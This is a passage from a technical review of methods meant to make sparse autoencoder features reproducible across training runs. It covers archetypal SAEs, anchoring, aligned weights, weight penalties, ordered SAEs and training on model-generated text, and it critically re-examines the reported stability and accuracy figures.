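Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found a simpler explanation. In the published code, each atom starts at one of the k-means centroids, and every run uses the same centroids. Two runs therefore begin with identical decoders. To separate the start from the constraint, they gave an ordinary TopK SAE the same centroids as its starting atoms:

| SAE | Agreement, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Agreement, Pythia 160M | Variance explained, Pythia 160M |
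|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.57 | 57% | 0.80 | 94% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.76 | 54% | 0.83 | 76% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.93 | 57% | 0.89 | 91% |

With the same initialization, the ordinary SAE's features agreed more across runs than the archetypal SAE's, as measured by mean cosine similarity after one-to-one matching. The ordinary SAE also reconstructed its inputs better.

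They also gave archetypal SAEs different random starts on Pythia 160M and tracked the distance between runs, measured as one minus the cosine similarity to the closest atom. This distance fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17. Brzozowski and Chung call this convergence from different starts stabilization, and argue that only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the features.

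The random start may have handicapped the archetypal SAEs, because thousands of centered centroids mostly cancel out in a random average, leaving each atom with hardly any direction of its own. The experiments also cover only photographs of rabbits and one layer of one language model. Still, the results show that the original comparison can't support the claim that the hull makes runs converge. A fairer test would rerun k-means with a new seed for every SAE, since k-means also depends on its starting positions.

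### Anchoring latents to known directions

Tang and colleagues suggest fixing some of the features in advance. Their motivation is a theorem that the loss does not determine a unique solution (non-identifiability). When features occur one at a time, the loss is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each feature exactly, which it can do without giving any feature its own latent.

Suppose the features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the encoder rows are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the decoder columns are (1.33, −0.67) and (−0.67, 1.33).

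| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 1 | (0, 1) |

The error is zero, but both latents respond to both features, and every encoder and decoder direction is 27° away from the nearest feature. This solution needs two active latents to represent one feature. With k = 1, zero error would require each feature's decoder column to point along the feature, so the directions are free to vary partly because more latents can be active than there are features present.

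Feature anchoring adds a penalty that pulls a few encoder rows and decoder columns toward directions the researcher already knows. On synthetic data with 1,000 features and 16,000 latents, it modestly raised the share of non-anchor features recovered with a cosine above 0.95, from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK.

The gain looked much larger on CLIP image embeddings, where each ImageNet class's average embedding stood in for a true feature. With 30 anchors, the mean similarity between these class averages and their closest latents rose from 0.52 to 0.85. But Tang and colleagues did not subtract the overall mean from the class averages. If the averages share a large component, a latent anchored to one class already points partly toward all the others, so the improvement may exaggerate what the SAE learned. This concern is an inference from their formula.

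Tang and colleagues measured recovery but did not measure agreement between seeds. The anchored latents would agree anyway, because every run pulls them toward the same directions, so the useful test would be whether the other latents also agree more.

### Constraining the weights

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung propose requiring the dot product of each latent's encoder row eᵢ and decoder column dᵢ to equal 1. Without biases, a latent that receives its own decoder column as input then reconstructs it exactly. Training adjusts a free vector, and the encoder row is that vector plus whatever multiple of dᵢ brings the dot product to 1. For example, if dᵢ is (1, 0) and the free vector is (0.2, 0.5), the encoder row is (1, 0.5).

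In ordinary SAEs, these products form two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. Latents with a product near 0 were less likely to have a counterpart in a second, larger SAE. The constraint removes the group near 0. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and k = 20, aligned TopK runs were closer to each other than ordinary runs were throughout training, although the paper shows this only as a curve. Reconstruction also generally improved. Tying the encoder fully to the decoder also prevented dead latents, but it made reconstruction worse.

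Brzozowski and Chung argue that the constraint removes a freedom to rotate the features. It can't remove all of that freedom, because the two mixed latents in the example above already satisfy the constraint: 1 × 1.33 − 0.5 × 0.67 = 1. The gain more likely comes from fewer latents failing early. The constraint keeps each encoder row responding to its own decoder column, and losing that response may be how latents that start out winning die. Both this explanation for the gain and this account of how latents die are inferences.

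Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalize the squared size of the weights. The decoder columns have a fixed length, so the penalty affects only the encoder. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds:

| Measure, live latents only | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly shared across seeds | Under 2% | About 35% |
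| Mean similarity to the closest latent | At most 0.32 | About 0.7 |
| Successful steering attempts, k = 40 | 6.3% | 13.0% |

Latents are strictly shared if they pass Paulo and Belrose's test, which uses both encoder rows and decoder columns. In a steering attempt, the researchers added a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations as it generated text, then used a language model to judge whether the text moved toward the latent's supposed meaning.

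These gains look smaller in absolute terms. The penalty left only about 1,700 latents alive at k = 40, so 35% of them is about 600 shared latents, compared with up to 330 without the penalty. For steering, Jedryszek and Crook drew 300 latents from each SAE, but only 185 from the penalized SAE received a usable explanation, and they steered only those 185. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate falls to 8.0%, which could easily differ from 6.3% by chance.

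The baseline is also unusually low compared with the 64% that Lim and colleagues found on the same model at k = 64, so some of the penalty's benefit may disappear in better-trained SAEs.

A tiny penalty can kill so many latents because it supplies the only gradient for a latent that has stopped winning, and Adam turns even a very small steady gradient into full-sized steps. The latent's encoder row shrinks, its scores fall, and it becomes even less likely to reenter the top k. Latents that frequently win also get gradients that restore their rows, so an early lead again reinforces itself. This explanation assumes that training uses Adam.

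Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from choosing a smaller dictionary automatically. They did not compare their SAE with an ordinary one with about 1,500 latents, which would have settled the question.

### Putting the latents in order

Two runs can learn the same features and still store them in a different order. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) remove this freedom in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* with an ordered SAE, an extreme version of the Matryoshka design. The first latent alone has to reconstruct the input, then the first two together, and so on through the whole dictionary. Early positions therefore go to the features that reduce reconstruction error most.

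Fixing the order of the latents can raise the usual stability scores only if it also changes which features the SAE learns, because researchers match latents before comparing them.

Wang and colleagues state a theorem that if only one sparse dictionary fits the data exactly, minimizing the ordered loss recovers the true features from most to least frequent. This conflicts with the hedging found in the narrow levels of Matryoshka SAEs. Suppose the first feature often occurs together with others. Tilting its atom slightly toward them lowers the error of the one-latent reconstruction in proportion to the tilt, while the error of the full dictionary rises only with the square of the tilt. A small enough tilt therefore lowers the total loss, so in general the true dictionary can't be the minimum if features occur together. This objection is an inference from the loss. The published proof considers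 changes only to the last atom, where the problem doesn't arise.

In ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, the order of the latents agreed well across runs, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8. The early latents were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs with randomly chosen levels, but this advantage reversed somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Over the full dictionary, ordered SAEs were less stable than the Matryoshka baselines. Their reconstruction was also slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints with similar losses.

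### Training on the model's own text

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, changed the training data instead of the SAE. They suspected that features become unstable when the training text is unlike anything the model has learned to handle, so they had each model generate text from only a start marker and trained TopK SAEs on that text with two seeds.

| Model | Shared features, own text | Shared features, other text | Other text |
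|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 71% | 61–71% | Instructions |
| Pythia 2.8B | 29% | 13–22% | Instructions |
| GPT-2 | 53% | 52–54% | Web and mixed sources |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55% | 58% | Web and mixed sources |
| Gemma 2B | 39% | 39–42% | Web and mixed sources |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18% | 22% | Web and mixed sources |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 9–11% | Web and mixed sources |

On Pythia 2.8B, training SAEs on the model's own text gave clearly more reproducible features than training them on instruction data. But for every model in the comparison with ordinary text, at least one ordinary dataset did better than generated text. One possible reason is that generated text is less varied. On Gemma 2B, for example, the first tokens of the generated texts covered only 0.4% of the vocabulary. Even so, classifiers that used the output of SAEs trained on generated text were more accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons.

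Agreement differs much more between models than between datasets. Unfinished training could explain part of this, because Cho and colleagues used only 100 to 150 million tokens and gave the three models with the least agreement the lowest learning rates. At a lower learning rate and with a similar number of tokens, more latents would stay close to their random starting directions. The experiments do not test this explanation.

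### Does preventing dead latents raise stability?

Few studies measured both dead latents and agreement between runs, and they point in different directions.

| Change | Dead latents | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned training | Fell to nearly zero | Rose |
| Penalty on the weights, Pythia 70M | Rose to about 90% | Rose among live latents |
| Archetypal SAE, DINOv2 | Rose from 0% to 2% | Rose from 0.54 to 0.93, with a shared start |
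| Resampling, in Liu's small transformer | Revived during training | Rose early, then fell below the baseline |
| Raising k from 64 to 256, Pythia 70M | Reached 69% | Fell from 64% to 3.4% |

In aligned training and in Lim and colleagues' SAEs with k = 256, fewer dead latents went with more agreement. The weight penalty and resampling showed the opposite pattern.

Some of the disagreement comes from how reproducibility is counted. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents, of which 200 are dead and 480 have a match in another run. The matched latents are 48% of the dictionary but 60% of the live latents. If the 200 dead latents revive without matches, the share among live latents drops to 48%. If the 320 unmatched live latents die instead, the share rises to 100%. The number of matched latents stays at 480 in both cases. Brzozowski and Chung mention a suggestion that different rates of dead latents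 may partly explain why Paulo and Belrose found TopK less reproducible than L1 training while Song and colleagues found the reverse.

In competitive learning, reviving a dead prototype can make runs agree more or less, depending on how many clusters the data has. In Bubeck and colleagues' example with two clusters, runs disagree because a third prototype can split either cluster. If that prototype were dead, every run would agree, so reviving it lowers the error but makes the runs disagree. If there were a third cluster, reviving the prototype would lower the error and make the runs agree more.

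Preventing latents from dying should raise stability when the dictionary is too small for the features that the data clearly support, and lower it when the extra latents could fit the data equally well in several ways. This is an inference, and testing it would require varying dictionary size and the number of dead latents separately, and reporting matches as a share of both all latents and live ones.

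### Runs can agree and be wrong

Two runs with the same seed and the same data in the same order will agree perfectly, whatever they learn. A shared starting point can have a similar effect even when the data differ. Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on Pythia 70M with two different text collections. With the same seed, the order of the latents agreed almost perfectly, and matched latents had a mean similarity of 0.8. They suspect this is mainly because the later latents hardly move during training, so much of what the two runs share is their random initial values.

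A shared bias can also make atoms look more alike than they are. Brzozowski and Chung found that k-means centroids of uncentered activations had an average cosine of 0.36 with each other on Pythia 160M and 0.30 on DINOv2. After mean-centering, both figures were close to zero. Suppose a share c of each atom's squared length lies along the mean, and the remaining parts of two atoms have a cosine of s. The cosine between the whole atoms is then

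c + (1 − c)s

With c = 0.36, two atoms whose remaining parts have a cosine of only 0.55 have an overall cosine of 0.71, so they count as the same feature under the usual cut-off of 0.7. *Archetypal SAE* describes standardizing the data, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

Synthetic data can separate agreement from correctness because the true features are known. Wang and colleagues built inputs from 100 features in 80 dimensions, with five present at a time, and trained ten SAEs of each kind:

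| SAE | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true features |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Matryoshka, fixed levels | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 |

The ordinary SAEs resembled each other (0.57) more than they resembled the true features (0.48). If two runs made independent errors, their similarity to each other would be roughly the square of their similarity to the true features. For ordered SAEs, 0.81² is 0.66, which matches the measured similarity between runs. For ordinary SAEs, 0.48² is only 0.23, far below 0.57, which suggests that different runs made many of the same mistakes. This check is rough because averages hide differences between latents and some matches arise by chance.

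The ordered SAEs' large lead may not be typical. The ordinary SAEs in this test had 3.5 times the reconstruction error of the ordered ones, so poor training may have held them back. In a second test with 32 features in 16 dimensions, ordered and TopK SAEs both reached a mean similarity of about 0.9 to the true features when all features were about equally common. Wang and colleagues also found that the usual reconstruction error was a poor indicator of how well an SAE had recovered the features. An error measure that weighted rare and common features equally was much better, but computing it requires knowing the true features.

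Fel and colleagues tested whether the learned features were correct, using collages of four objects each, drawn from sets of 9 to 20. For each object, they picked the latent that best indicated its presence. On DINOv2 activations, archetypal SAEs reached 95% accuracy and TopK SAEs 81%. With 20 objects, a latent that never activates is right 80% of the time, so the TopK score is less impressive than it sounds. The archetypal SAEs' accuracy is a better argument for the method than their agreement across runs. However, the comparison included no ordinary SAE initialized from the same centroids, so here too the benefit could come from the initialization rather than the constraint.
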